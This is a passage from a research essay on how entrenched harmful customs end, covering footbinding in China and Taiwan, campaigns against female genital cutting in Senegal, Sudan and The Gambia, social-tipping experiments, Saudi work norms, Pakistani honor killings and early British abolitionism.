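Mackie's account fits the speed with which footbinding ended. It also fits the missionary Justus Doolittle's 1865 report that some Chinese parents thought footbinding useless but felt they had to do it for the sake of a proper marriage, as people caught in a convention would. Mackie also argues that general modernization came too late and too gradually to be responsible. Footbinding was ending in the cities by 1912, but in a survey of city dwellers, parents had arranged 54 percent of marriages made between 1900 and 1938, and the proportion fell to 1 percent only in the late 1970s.

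But the direct evidence that the pledges worked is thin. Hadshar observes that it is mostly the societies' own records and the fact that the campaign came before the bans. The societies' 300,000 members were less than one in a thousand of China's roughly 400 million people. The pledges could still have worked if members were concentrated in particular towns, because marriage markets were local, and one that tipped could help to tip its neighbors. But the model depends on the share of families in a district who pledged, and Mackie doesn't give that share for any district. Membership lists also don't show how many sons actually married women with natural feet.

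### What a daughter's work was worth

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates think the attention to marriage has led people to overlook what footbound girls did all day. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they argue that poor villagers could not have afforded a custom that made their daughters useless. A six-year-old with freshly bound feet could still spin, weave and sew, and because the pain made it hard to run off and play, she kept making things her family used or sold.

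They based this argument on the memories of women who had lived through the change. According to Santa Rosa Junior College's *China and Foot-binding*, they interviewed more than 1,800 elderly women in remote villages. One, an 80-year-old in Shaanxi province, said neighbors used to bring her raw cotton to spin and pay her in money or steamed bread. She also wove straw hats, which her father sold at the market.

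On this account, footbinding ended when machines took over that work. A new road, railroad or dredged river brought factory thread and cloth into a county's markets at prices no household could match. Some women remembered when raw cotton sold for more than the thread they could spin from it, so spinning lost money. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), the anthropologist Melissa Brown suggested that cheap goods arriving by road or railroad, rather than social pressure, ended rural footbinding.

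In *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips tested part of this account using two surveys, one of 4,973 women in Sichuan, interviewed in the early 1990s, and one of 2,710 women in 11 other inland provinces, interviewed between 2006 and 2011. Most of the women were born between 1905 and 1942. About 57 percent of those born before 1943 had their feet bound for at least a short time, usually by their mothers.

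Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips compared girls who had made goods for sale, wages or exchange with girls who had not, allowing for differences in birth year, county, family wealth and education. Girls who did this commercial handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet across the 11 provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Whether a girl had heard that footbinding was forbidden made no difference to whether she had bound feet. About two-thirds of the women asked had heard of a prohibition, so lack of publicity does not explain this result.

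After 1911 various governments and warlords sent soldiers and inspectors into the villages to fine families whose daughters or wives had bound feet. The women recalled that many took off their bindings to avoid the fine and put them back on when the inspectors had gone. An official who counted unbound feet during an inspection would therefore have greatly overestimated the law's effect.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also found evidence against the campaigners' claim that footbinding had made women unproductive. Girls with bound feet spun as much per day as girls without, if not more. In some counties, girls spun more than the enslaved girls and women at Thomas Jefferson's plantations had with similar equipment. So the women Liang called "parasites" had been supporting their families, and the reformers were wrong about a claim that many of them considered decisive.

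### How strong is the labor account?

Hadshar, who describes herself as a nonspecialist and spent about a week on the secondary literature, leans toward the labor account for the countryside but finds several weaknesses in it. Bossen and Gates report that the odds of having bound feet were 2.1 times as high for girls who earned income from handwork, but they did not control for differences such as family wealth. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips controlled for such differences and found a much smaller effect. Their result for the 11 provinces narrowly missed statistical significance when they checked it by repeatedly resampling the data, although the Sichuan result held up. Hadshar would also expect footbound girls to have spun more than others if binding was a way of making them work, but they did not.

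She is especially worried about Sichuan, where Bossen and Gates give a figure of 2.5 and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips give 1.05. Much of that gap may arise because the first figure seems to be a ratio of odds and the second a ratio of probabilities. Suppose mothers bound the feet of 90 percent of girls who did no paid handwork and 96 percent of girls who did. That six-point difference would give a ratio of 2.7 for the odds (24 to 1 against 9 to 1) but only 1.07 for the probabilities.

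A correlation between handwork and binding could also mean that binding led to handwork, since a girl who could not walk comfortably to the fields was an obvious choice for spinning. And even if mothers did bind their daughters to keep them at work, the surveys are better evidence of which girls within a county had bound feet than of why whole counties gave up the custom. To explain why counties gave it up, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips rely on the timing of new transport routes and the memories of old traders.

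Their test of prohibitions has a similar limit. A girl's knowledge of the law is a poor proxy for her mother's. And if officials enforced a ban throughout a county in a particular year, it would have affected girls whether or not they had heard of it, so comparing those who had with those who had not would miss its effect.

The anthropologist John Shepherd rejects the labor account. In *Footbinding as Fashion* (2019), he argues that bound feet were an arbitrary mark of status, and he credits the campaign and the prohibitions with ending the practice. Hadshar reports that he found no more footbinding in places in Hebei province with more commercial handwork. She considers his data too coarse to overturn the interviews, but his finding does show that the link between handwork and footbinding is not strong enough to appear everywhere.

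The argument about marriage is also unsettled. Melissa Brown, Bossen and colleagues studied 7,314 rural women for *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012). They found that two-thirds did not marry into a better-off family than their own, and 22 percent of all the women married into a worse-off one. In most regions bound feet made no significant difference to whom a woman married, although mothers had told their daughters that the pain would get them a better husband.

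This finding damages Mackie's theory less than it may seem to. If nearly everyone binds, bound feet give nobody an advantage, and the convention needs only a penalty for girls with natural feet, or a belief that there is one. If girls with natural feet really married as well as the others, parents feared a penalty that didn't exist. Mackie calls a belief that survives because it is too risky to test a "belief trap", and few mothers would have risked a daughter's future to test this one.

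Gates had shown Mackie some of her results before he published his article. Her respondents almost never remembered receiving anti-footbinding propaganda, and she concluded that the reform societies had little to do with ending footbinding outside the cities and the elite. Mackie replied in a footnote that her data complemented his theory. Families had openly discussed the trade-off between a daughter's marriage and the heavy work they needed from her. He also saw signs in her work that the societies and the habits of the elite had influenced villagers indirectly.

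The worked example supports part of Mackie's reply. Cheap factory yarn would reduce earnings from handwork and so lower the value of binding, as persuasion does. That could lower the tipping point enough for a small pledge group to succeed. With the original payoffs, if everyone else in the district binds, a family gets 0 from binding and −4 from natural feet. But if factory yarn lowers the payoff from binding by more than 4, natural feet become the better choice even for a family acting alone, without anyone signing a pledge or hearing an argument. The convention model still holds in that case, but the societies Mackie credits play no part in ending footbinding.

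The economists Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, also combine the two motives. They argue that families bound their daughters' feet more when men had better chances of rising in society, because daughters then had more to gain from marrying well, and less when women's labor was too valuable to lose. An earlier draft, quoted in Conversable Economist's *some economics of foot binding* (2019), used this argument to explain the decline. China abolished its civil service examinations, the main way for men to rise, in 1905, and girls gained more opportunities over the following decades. But Fan and Wu's historical records are sparse, and the examinations ended so close to the campaign and the arrival of the mills that timing alone doesn't favor any of the three explanations.

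### Sugar and unbinding in Taiwan

Taiwan provides stronger causal evidence than the mainland. Japan ruled the island from 1895, and its officials counted bound feet in the census. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that 68 percent of adult women had bound feet in 1905 and 11 percent in 1920, though its historical section gives these figures for the Hoklo, the large majority of the population, whose ancestors had come from Fujian province. Hardly any Hakka women in Taiwan had bound feet.

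Sparing young girls cannot alone explain such a steep fall in 15 years. Grown women must also have taken off their bindings and gone through a painful recovery that restored part of their strength and mobility. Among women who had ever had bound feet, the share who had done this rose from 0.7 percent by 1905 to 63 percent by 1915.

The colonial government had campaigned against footbinding since 1895. Fearing a backlash, it avoided a ban at first and instead placed articles in newspapers, sent doctors and intellectuals to speak in schools, and sponsored societies run by local doctors, businessmen and scholars. Cheng and colleagues think this campaign persuaded many parents. In 1905, 75 to 80 percent of women over about 25 had bound feet, compared with 68 percent of those aged 16 to 20 and 55 percent of girls aged 11 to 15. Most of the youngest group reached the usual binding age after the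 campaign began. There was no comparable place without a campaign, so something else about Japanese rule may have contributed. The drop did, however, come before the sugar boom.

The campaign had not persuaded grown women to unbind. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of that later change to sugarcane. In 1919 a jia (a local unit of land) of rice took about 16 days of women's work, while a jia of cane took 79. As the area planted with cane grew ninefold between 1903 and 1918, women who could stand and carry became much more valuable as workers.

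Cheng and colleagues compared 197 townships to see whether more women unbound where cane had expanded most. A simple comparison could mislead, because conservatism might lead a farmer both to refuse a new crop and to insist that his wife keep her feet bound. So they used the narrow-gauge railroads that sugar companies built to carry cane to their mills. These lines carried no passengers or other goods, so they should have affected women's feet only by making it easier to grow cane. They estimated how much of each township's growth in cane the railroads accounted for, then checked whether more women unbound where that part was larger.

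The working paper's main estimate is that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of land under cane, or about 11 percentage points, raised the share of women who had unbound their feet by 18.9 points. The exact size is uncertain. A later passage gives a lower value for the same estimate, which would make the effect about 14 points. Two further checks, one giving every township equal weight and the other leaving out remote areas, put it at about 10 or 11. All of these effects are substantial, but the railroad map dates from 1919, so some lines may have been built where cane already grew instead of encouraging its planting.

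The estimate also compares townships with one another, so it does not measure how much of the island's unbinding came from sugar. The government outlawed the binding of young girls' feet in 1915, the year of the census that counted the unbound women. The rule let adults keep their bindings but added to the pressure on them to unbind. It could account for part of the change that all the townships shared, but because it applied everywhere, it could not explain why cane townships changed more unless officials enforced it more strictly there.

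The work did not necessarily give women more power at home. *Nye økonomiske muligheder frigjorde kinesiske kvinderne fra traditionen med liljefødder* (2022), a Danish blog post from Punditokraterne, reprints the highlights of the published version, which report no evidence that women's greater bargaining power was a major reason for unbinding. Families may simply have needed stronger workers.

Cheng and colleagues also found support for the marriage motive, which many proponents of the labor account reject. Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet, and a fair number of them married Hoklo women. If Hoklo parents bound their daughters' feet to help them marry, they would have done so less often where more Hakka lived nearby. In prefectures where the Hakka made up less than 1 percent of the population, 77.5 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet, compared with 34.6 percent where the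 Hakka made up more than 40 percent.

The Hakka in neighboring villages had about as much influence on Hoklo parents as the Hakka in the parents' own village. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for the marriage motive, since Hoklo daughters might marry the sons of Hakka families in neighboring villages. If the parents had only been imitating their neighbors, the Hakka in their own village should have mattered more, because the parents met them more often. But Cheng and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, since less traditional Hoklo families could have chosen to live near the Hakka.

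Hoklo footbinding also dropped sharply once the Hakka share of a village passed about 6 percent. This looks like the kind of tipping point Mackie describes, though it is much lower than the 50 percent in the worked example. The evidence is suggestive at best, but it may be the closest anyone has come to seeing his model in the data.

Cheng and colleagues collect other figures that also link footbinding to marriage. Hoklo women with natural feet first married at an average age of 20.4, compared with 18.6 for women whose feet had once been bound. In Sichuan, 34 percent of women with bound feet married into better-off families, compared with 30 percent of other women. Wealthier parents were more likely to bind their daughters' feet, which might explain some of these differences. Even so, the claim that footbinding had no effect on marriage is too strong to apply to every region.

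### The towns and the countryside

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers who credit the campaign mostly write about cities and the educated, while those who credit the economy mostly interviewed villagers.

The campaign probably mattered in the towns. Families in coastal cities seem to have stopped binding girls' feet in the first two decades of the 20th century, when the anti-footbinding societies were strongest. Hadshar notes that the first societies appeared before China was importing large quantities of foreign yarn, and that only about a quarter of China's yarn was machine-spun by 1911. Evidence from Taiwan adds some support, since fewer parents there bound their daughters' feet during ten years of campaigning, before sugar cane had changed the value of women's work.

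The pledge is a good explanation of how townspeople could have stopped footbinding together, but there is little direct evidence that it happened this way. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips point out that mills were opening in the same coastal cities at the same time, and that no survey counted bound feet there. They also warn against assuming that elite families had no economic interest in their daughters' handwork. The Beijing study of 1997 provides rare urban data. It found bound-foot deformities in 38 percent of women aged 80 and over and 18 percent of those in their seventies, but many of these women may have grown up in villages and moved to the city later. The best test would be to find the societies' local membership lists and see whether binding ended sooner in towns where many families had pledged than in similar towns with the same access to factory goods.

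The economic explanation is stronger in the countryside. About 87 percent of the women surveyed were illiterate, and the campaign worked largely through pamphlets and meetings in cities. Village women seldom remembered hearing its arguments, and many tried to wait out the state's fines. The decline of handwork also fits the uneven way the custom disappeared from county to county. *Feet and Fabrication*, a study of two counties in Shaanxi, concludes that changes in textile production undercut footbinding there.

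Even so, the roads and rivers that brought factory cloth to a village also brought officials, returning students and news of what city families now wanted in a bride, so the campaign could have reached mothers who never saw a pamphlet. Hadshar thinks economic change made it close to inevitable that footbinding would end in the first half of the twentieth century, and that the campaign brought the end forward in the towns by years, possibly decades. The claim about the campaign is plausible, but the inevitability is harder to accept with much confidence, because Doolittle had watched footbinding spread as families grew richer and expected it to reach every family that could afford it. Whether or not the end was inevitable, a girl whose mother gave up binding in 1905 instead of 1925 kept the use of her feet.

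## Have these methods worked when tried deliberately elsewhere?

Mackie wrote about footbinding in 1996 partly to recommend a way to end female genital cutting. He thought that many African parents had their daughters cut for the same reason that Chinese parents had bound their daughters' feet, and that a public pledge could end both customs. Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for nonmedical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefit and can cause hemorrhage, infection, dangerous births and death. It has affected more than 230 million women and girls, according to UNICEF figures cited in the Associated Press article *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting*.

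### Public pledges in Senegal

Campaigners had spent two decades teaching people about the medical dangers of female genital cutting. *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia* (Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues, 2011) reports that this raised awareness but did not lead large numbers of families to stop. As in China, a mother who was persuaded could still fear for her daughter's marriage prospects.

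Senegalese villagers came up with the public pledge independently of Mackie's theory. In July 1997 women in the village of Malicounda Bambara announced that their community would stop cutting girls. They had taken classes run by Tostan, an organization the American educator Molly Melching founded in Senegal in 1991. Some neighboring villages were furious. Demba Diawara, an imam from the area, supported the women, but families in his village married into many others, and he realized that no village could safely stop alone. He walked from village to village to discuss this with relatives, and in February 1998 thirteen villages made a joint declaration at Diabougou.

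Tostan's program lasts about three years. Villagers take classes in their own language, where they discuss human rights and health, learn to read and do arithmetic, and plan local projects. Cutting is one topic among many. Mackie and LeJeune (2009), in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, explain that this breadth matters because villagers have good reason to suspect outsiders who care only about one intimate custom, but may listen to people who have already helped them with easier problems.

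The classes also introduce an alternative that some participants have never considered. In one study of 223 women in Mali, many said they had never thought of leaving a girl uncut. Where every woman has been cut, the complications can seem a normal part of being female. Mackie and LeJeune describe a Tostan facilitator who told villagers about footbinding, and they were horrified that parents could do such a thing. The facilitator said that Europeans felt the same way about parents who cut their daughters. When the villagers protested that they did it to help the girls, the facilitator replied that Chinese parents had bound their daughters' feet for the same reason.

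Participants then take the discussion to relatives elsewhere. Tostan estimates that working directly with about 50 people in each of five villages is enough to reach 30 villages with 24,000 inhabitants, so the program has to teach only about one person in a hundred. Undecided villages can send delegates to a declaration to see whether those who stopped have regretted it. Each family promises to stop if enough others do, and the ceremony lets them all see that this condition has been met.

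More than 3,500 villages had joined declarations by 2009, and Tostan counted 5,368 by May 2011. Those counts don't measure how many girls the ceremony protected. Diop and Askew tried to find out by comparing 20 program villages in southern Senegal with 20 similar villages. Mothers in the program villages, including those who had not attended the classes, reported less cutting of daughters aged ten and under than before. Mothers in the comparison villages reported no such change.

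Senegal outlawed cutting in 1999, but the law applied to both groups of villages, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Some of the difference might come from false reporting, since a mother who has publicly promised not to cut her daughter has an extra reason to deny doing so. In a 2012 review, Berg and Denison found only eight controlled studies of programs against cutting anywhere, and judged them all weak. Tostan's program probably reduced cutting, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, and no study has separated the effect of the pledge from that of three years of classes.

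### Do parents cut their daughters so that they can marry?

Shell-Duncan and colleagues tested Mackie's explanation that cutting is a marriage convention, using about 300 interviews and a survey of 1,220 mothers in Senegal and The Gambia. If he were right, people should have said that an uncut girl would struggle to find a husband. But 72 percent of the mothers rejected that statement, including 68 percent of those who had been cut. About 12 percent of marriages were between a cut woman and a man from a noncutting family, or an uncut woman and a man from a cutting family. Mackie's theory also predicts that cutting will spread through intermarriage, but it had not done so despite generations of marriage between the Mandinka, nearly all of whom practice it, and the Wolof, who mostly do not.

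These mothers feared how other women would treat someone who was uncut. Women who had been cut called uncut women *solima*, an insult that also means rude, ignorant and unclean, and kept them out of some ceremonies and, by some accounts, out of family decisions. A young wife who moves to her husband's village needs these women's help when she is ill, short of money or in a dispute. Cutting shows them that she has learned to respect her elders, and she gains authority over younger women as she ages. Some women chose to be cut long after they married, which the need for a husband cannot explain.

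Shell-Duncan and colleagues call this a peer convention. Families still depend on one another's choices, but the people who must change together are the women in a social network, especially the older women, and their families. A pledge by young parents might not influence the mothers-in-law who do the shaming. The study did not sample either country as a whole. Some of its Senegalese villages had also been through Tostan's program, which may have weakened the link with marriage before the researchers asked about it.

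In Sudan, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues went further and questioned whether families coordinate at all. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015) began with a simple model in which a family gains *b* from a successful marriage and loses *c* by cutting a daughter. A marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share *q* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *qb* − *c* and a family that doesn't can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. The tipping point, where the two are equal, is *q* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). If *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, for example, every family does better by cutting when more than 60 percent of families cut, and by not cutting when fewer do. The share of families who cut should therefore end up near 100 percent or near zero in each community.

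The researchers needed data that did not depend on parents' honesty to test whether communities divide this way. In the state of Gezira, families put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

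One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The other 44 had rates between zero and 100 percent, with no gap separating high rates from low ones. Efferson and colleagues considered whether each village contained two separate marriage pools, one that cut and one that did not. If so, attitudes should have formed two clusters. They gave 2,260 adults a test of how readily they linked pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words, and the scores formed a single cluster. Cutting and noncutting families seemed to live next door to each other.

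This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Mackie's model, in which every family has the same payoffs, but weaker evidence against the idea that families influence one another. Suppose some families would stop if a tenth of their neighbors did, others would wait for half, and a few would never stop. A village could then settle at a cutting rate of 40 or 70 percent, even though most families' decisions depended on what their neighbors did. Efferson and colleagues say they have not shown that coordination is irrelevant, and some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting.

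In a University of Zurich account of the study, Vogt warns that a declaration may bring together only the families already inclined to stop, without changing the others' minds. The study did not test any program, as Efferson told Dewedar, a journalist at SciDev.Net, so it does not show that Tostan's declarations failed.

Mackie had already widened his theory by then. With LeJeune, he distinguished conventions from social norms by why people comply. Drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else even without the threat of punishment, because driving on the other side is dangerous. People follow a social norm to win approval or avoid insults, sometimes against their own interest. In their revised account, marriage, social approval or both can sustain cutting, and religion, rites of passage and ideas of female modesty can reinforce it. The remedy is much the same in each case. Families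 need to see that others' expectations have changed and conclude that sparing a girl is the better way to care for her.

The wider theory fits the Senegambian evidence well, but it is harder to refute because almost any pattern of cutting fits some mixture of these causes. *The socioeconomic dynamics of trends in female genital mutilation/cutting across Africa* (2020) found that rates had fallen proportionally faster in countries where cutting was already less common, and took this as support for the convention theory. But people in those countries also meet more uncut women and see them marry and raise children, so the same pattern could appear without a tipping point. The expected chain of persuasion was hard to find among Somalis in Norway. *Blurred transitions of female genital cutting in a Norwegian Somali community* (2019) reports that many people kept their views to themselves, and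 that several distrusted those who spoke out against cutting, suspecting they only wanted to avoid condemnation or prosecution. A pledge may be less convincing for the same reason where the law punishes cutting.

### A family argument on film

If neighbors already disagree about female genital cutting, a campaign may not need to bring in an opposing view from outside. Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, tested this with four versions of a 90-minute film about a Sudanese family. All four had the same main plot, but three added about 27 minutes in which relatives argued over whether to cut the family's girls. The relatives argued about health, purity and religion in one version, marriage prospects in another, and all of these in the third. The films did not associate their villains with either side. Each argument ended when the family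 consulted the grandfather, who approved of stopping the practice.

In the first experiment, 189 people in five communities each watched one version and took the word-and-picture test immediately afterward, according to IBTimes UK's *How movies can change the fight against female genital mutilation*. Of those who saw the version without the argument, 36 percent had more positive associations with uncut girls than with cut ones, compared with 67 to 73 percent of those who saw another version. Half an hour of dialogue raised average scores by 55 to 64 percent of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for its length.

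The second experiment showed each group of neighboring communities a single version of the film, so that people would not compare different versions. About a week after the screening, only the version that combined both kinds of argument still had a measurable effect, about 10 or 11 percent of a standard deviation. Most of the change came from people who were already less hostile to uncut girls.

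Vogt and colleagues suggest that the effect might last if television repeated such stories for months. But they measured attitudes, not whether any family that saw the film later decided against cutting a daughter. They also didn't test whether viewers talked to one another about cutting afterward, which they would need to do to change a social norm.

### The backlash in The Gambia

The Gambia, which Senegal surrounds on three sides, banned female genital cutting in 2015, but prosecutors brought fewer than a dozen cases in the following decade (Africanews, *'Everything was removed'*, 2026). A court convicted a cutter and two mothers in 2023. Religious leaders then paid the women's fines and called the ban foreign and un-Islamic, and the Supreme Islamic Council declared cutting a religious requirement (The Standard, *The Gambia at risk of rolling back anti-FGM laws*, 2026). Parliament rejected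 a repeal bill in July 2024, so its sponsor and several religious leaders took the ban to the Supreme Court.

The court heard medical and government witnesses in July 2026, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). The case was still open on 3 August, when allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) carried a commentary on it. UNICEF's representative told the Associated Press that if The Gambia withdrew legal protection against cutting, it would be the first country to do so. Two babies, one of them a month old, died after cutting in 2025. Asked in court about the deaths, a prominent Muslim leader called them God's will, according to allAfrica's *West Africa*.

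In the latest national survey, from 2019–20, 73 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting, compared with 78 percent in 2006. In the Upper River Region the figure was 97 percent. These figures provide almost no evidence about the ban's effect, because most Gambian women who have been cut were cut before they were five, and a girl born in 2015 will not enter the surveyed age group until 2030.

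The dispute shows how opponents of reform can turn a custom into a test of loyalty. A family that stops cutting may now appear to side with foreigners against its religion, a risk that neither the marriage model nor the peer model includes. One Gambian organization is working within families instead, and has helped set up more than 30 clubs where fathers discuss cutting, child marriage and violence. Adama Baldeh, a member, had refused to believe the warnings until his daughter began to suffer severe pain every month. He has since refused to let anyone cut his granddaughter. The Associated Press gives no figures, however, on whether the clubs have reduced cutting.

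### Tipping points in the laboratory

It is hard to measure a tipping point in villages because researchers cannot decide how many families will pledge. Damon Centola and colleagues could control the equivalent number in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people each. In each round, a computer paired the players and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, winning a little money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. After enough rounds with changing partners, everyone in a group used the same name.

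The researchers then brought in confederates who always typed a different name. When the confederates made up less than about 25 percent of a group, they failed. At about 25 percent or more, they won over most or all of the others. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

A simplified example shows why a few more confederates can matter so much. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the last five partners and types the name that most of them used. If 15 percent of players are confederates, the chance that at least three of those five were confederates is under 3 percent. If 25 percent are, it is about 10 percent. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch. With 15 percent, the new name stalls at about a fifth of all plays, while with 25 percent it spreads through the group.

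The 25 percent figure does not apply to a marriage market. Players had no reason to care which name won, and the convention they abandoned was minutes old. A player who guessed wrong lost a few cents and could try again in the next round. A mother decides about cutting once for each daughter, cannot undo the decision, and may wait 15 years to learn whether the girl will find a husband. The confederates never gave up, whereas a family that pledges may give in when the insults begin. The threshold depends on what people stand to gain or lose, and for footbinding in Taiwan it may have been well below 25 percent.

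In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied why groups keep norms that their members would gain from changing. Players earned more by matching the people they met, but over time more and more of them came to prefer a different choice from the one their group had settled on. Many groups never switched, even though everyone could have gained, because the first players to switch would have earned less. A model that compared the cost of standing out with the benefit of changing correctly predicted whether groups would switch in 96 percent of cases. When players could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they often set it so high that their group didn't switch. Most groups did switch when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of what they would gain.

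Group identity can stop tipping altogether. Ehret and colleagues ran a similar game around the 2020 American elections for *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022). Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between images associated with the Democrats and the Republicans, with identical payoffs. When the incentives changed to favor a new choice, the groups with neutral labels switched quickly, but the groups with partisan images got stuck in a disagreement that cost their members money. A Gambian family that connects cutting with Islam has far more at stake than the players in this game did.

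A campaign's success also depends on whom it recruits first. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr modeled this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020). Programs tend to recruit the people most willing to change, who are the easiest to find. But if those people would have abandoned the tradition anyway, the rest of the village learns little from their example, and everyone left is harder to persuade. In the models, change spread more reliably when the program recruited a cross section of the village.

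### What Saudi men thought other men believed

Where pluralistic ignorance keeps a custom going, reformers may be able to end it by telling people what others really think, without organizing a pledge. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a test of this in Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands great influence over whether their wives worked.

Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room agreed. About 87 percent of the men agreed, but roughly three-quarters underestimated the support within their group. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose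 between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with employers.

Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of the wives of men who had heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. About 6 percent had gone to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The share who had such a job was only slightly higher, and that difference could have been chance.

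Few experiments come closer to changing a practice through truthful information alone. It cost little, and each man was free to ignore the information. It worked because most of the men already supported women working. Where most men opposed it, publishing the true figure could have had the opposite effect. The men also had to take only a small, private step, at a time when the Saudi government was encouraging women to work. By contrast, a mother in The Gambia who learned that her neighbors privately disliked cutting would still not know whether they would keep insulting an uncut girl in public.

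### Honor killing in Pakistan

Appiah ended his 2010 book with honor killings, which were still happening. In an honor killing, relatives murder someone, usually a woman, whom they accuse of disgracing the family by her choice of partner or her sexual conduct. In 1999, Samia Sarwar was trying to divorce a violent husband when a gunman who had arrived with her mother shot her dead in her lawyer's office in Lahore. Appiah saw the same pattern as in dueling. Murder was already a crime, and many Muslim scholars said that Islam forbade these killings, but a family could still feel that its honor required one. He argued that reformers should appeal to honor instead of dismissing it, by persuading Pakistanis that such a killing disgraces the family and the nation.

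Something similar happened in Pakistan in 2016. Sharmeen Obaid-Chinoy won an Academy Award for *A Girl in the River*, a documentary about a young woman who survived when her father shot her and left her in a river. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met the filmmaker and said there was no honor in such killings. That July the brother of Qandeel Baloch, a social media star, strangled her and told reporters he was proud of it. At the time, a murder victim's heirs could pardon the killer, and in an honor killing the heirs and the killer usually belonged to the same family. In October parliament closed part of this loophole by requiring a life sentence for an honor killing even if the heirs pardoned the killer.

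A court gave Baloch's brother a life sentence in 2019, but an appeals court acquitted him in 2022 after his mother pardoned him. The law made this possible because it still lets a family forgive a murder that isn't classed as an honor killing, which gives a killer a strong reason to deny that honor was his motive.

The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan counted nearly 1,100 women killed for honor in 2015 and 405 honor killings in 2024. Its counts may miss killings because it relies heavily on press reports, and families can pass a murder off as suicide or an accident. The tougher law also gives families a stronger reason to hide the motive. The Sustainable Social Development Organization, a Pakistani research group that collects police figures, counted 547 cases in 2024 and put the conviction rate at 0.5 percent. It isn't possible to tell from either count whether these killings have become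 rarer, and nobody has compared districts with and without a campaign of the kind Appiah proposed.

In July 2025 a video of men shooting a couple in Balochistan province spread across Pakistan. A tribal leader had reportedly ordered the killing. Politicians, clerics and journalists condemned the killers, and police arrested more than a dozen people. The dead woman's mother then recorded a statement defending the killing as local custom, and police arrested her too. Much of the country found the murder shameful, but the killers had let someone film them, which suggests they expected approval from the people whose respect they cared about.

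## What did the movement against British slavery do that argument had not?

The campaigns against footbinding and female genital cutting asked families to give up a practice of their own. Most British opponents of slavery owned no slaves, and West Indian planters had no intention of freeing theirs. Abolitionists therefore had to get Parliament to stop other people from keeping slaves, at a time when most British adults could not vote.

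People had argued against slavery long before the movement began. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* quotes the 17th-century Puritan Richard Baxter, who thought slave traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians". The evangelist George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of slave owners in the American South, yet he owned more than fifty slaves himself. Kaufmann and Pape write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the 18th century. That may overstate how many had thought about it. No sizable group demanded action until the 1780s.

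### The slave trade, 1787–1807

Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but Parliament quickly dismissed the idea. Four years later, 12 men founded a committee in London to campaign against the trade. Nine of them were Quakers, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). Quakers also provided much of the money, but they left the public leadership to Anglicans, who would alarm Parliament less. Thomas Clarkson, the chief investigator, was known to have little sympathy for democratic demands, and William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, was a Tory. The committee attacked the trade rather than slavery itself because its members expected slavery to die out once planters could no longer buy new captives.

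Clarkson questioned sailors in the slaving ports and bought handcuffs, leg irons and thumbscrews to show at public meetings, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Anti-Slavery Movement*. Two formerly enslaved men gave British readers firsthand accounts of slavery. Ottobah Cugoano published an attack on the trade in 1787, and Olaudah Equiano published his life story in 1789, just before a parliamentary inquiry, according to Seen & Unseen.

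Local committees then collected signatures for petitions. In Manchester, 11,000 people, about a fifth of the town, signed in 1788. Kaufmann and Pape call these the first major mass petitions in British politics, although Davis points out in The New York Review of Books that supporters of the radical John Wilkes had already sent Parliament large numbers of petitions from all over the country. The table shows Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the largest antislavery campaigns.

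| Campaign | Petitions | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | More than 60,000 | The Commons rejected abolition of the trade in 1791 |
| 1791–92 | 519 | About 390,000 | The Commons voted for abolition in 1792; the Lords blocked it |
| 1814 | — | 750,000 | Britain pressed other powers to end their slave trades, with little success |
| 1833 | 5,020 | Nearly 1.5 million | Parliament passed the emancipation act |

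Abolitionists also asked households to stop buying West Indian sugar. The boycott gave women, who had no vote, a way to act against slavery every day, and HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits it with uniting people across social and religious divides. Nobody counted the people who gave up sugar, but planters produced a record amount in 1805, so the boycott probably did more to recruit supporters than to hurt sales.

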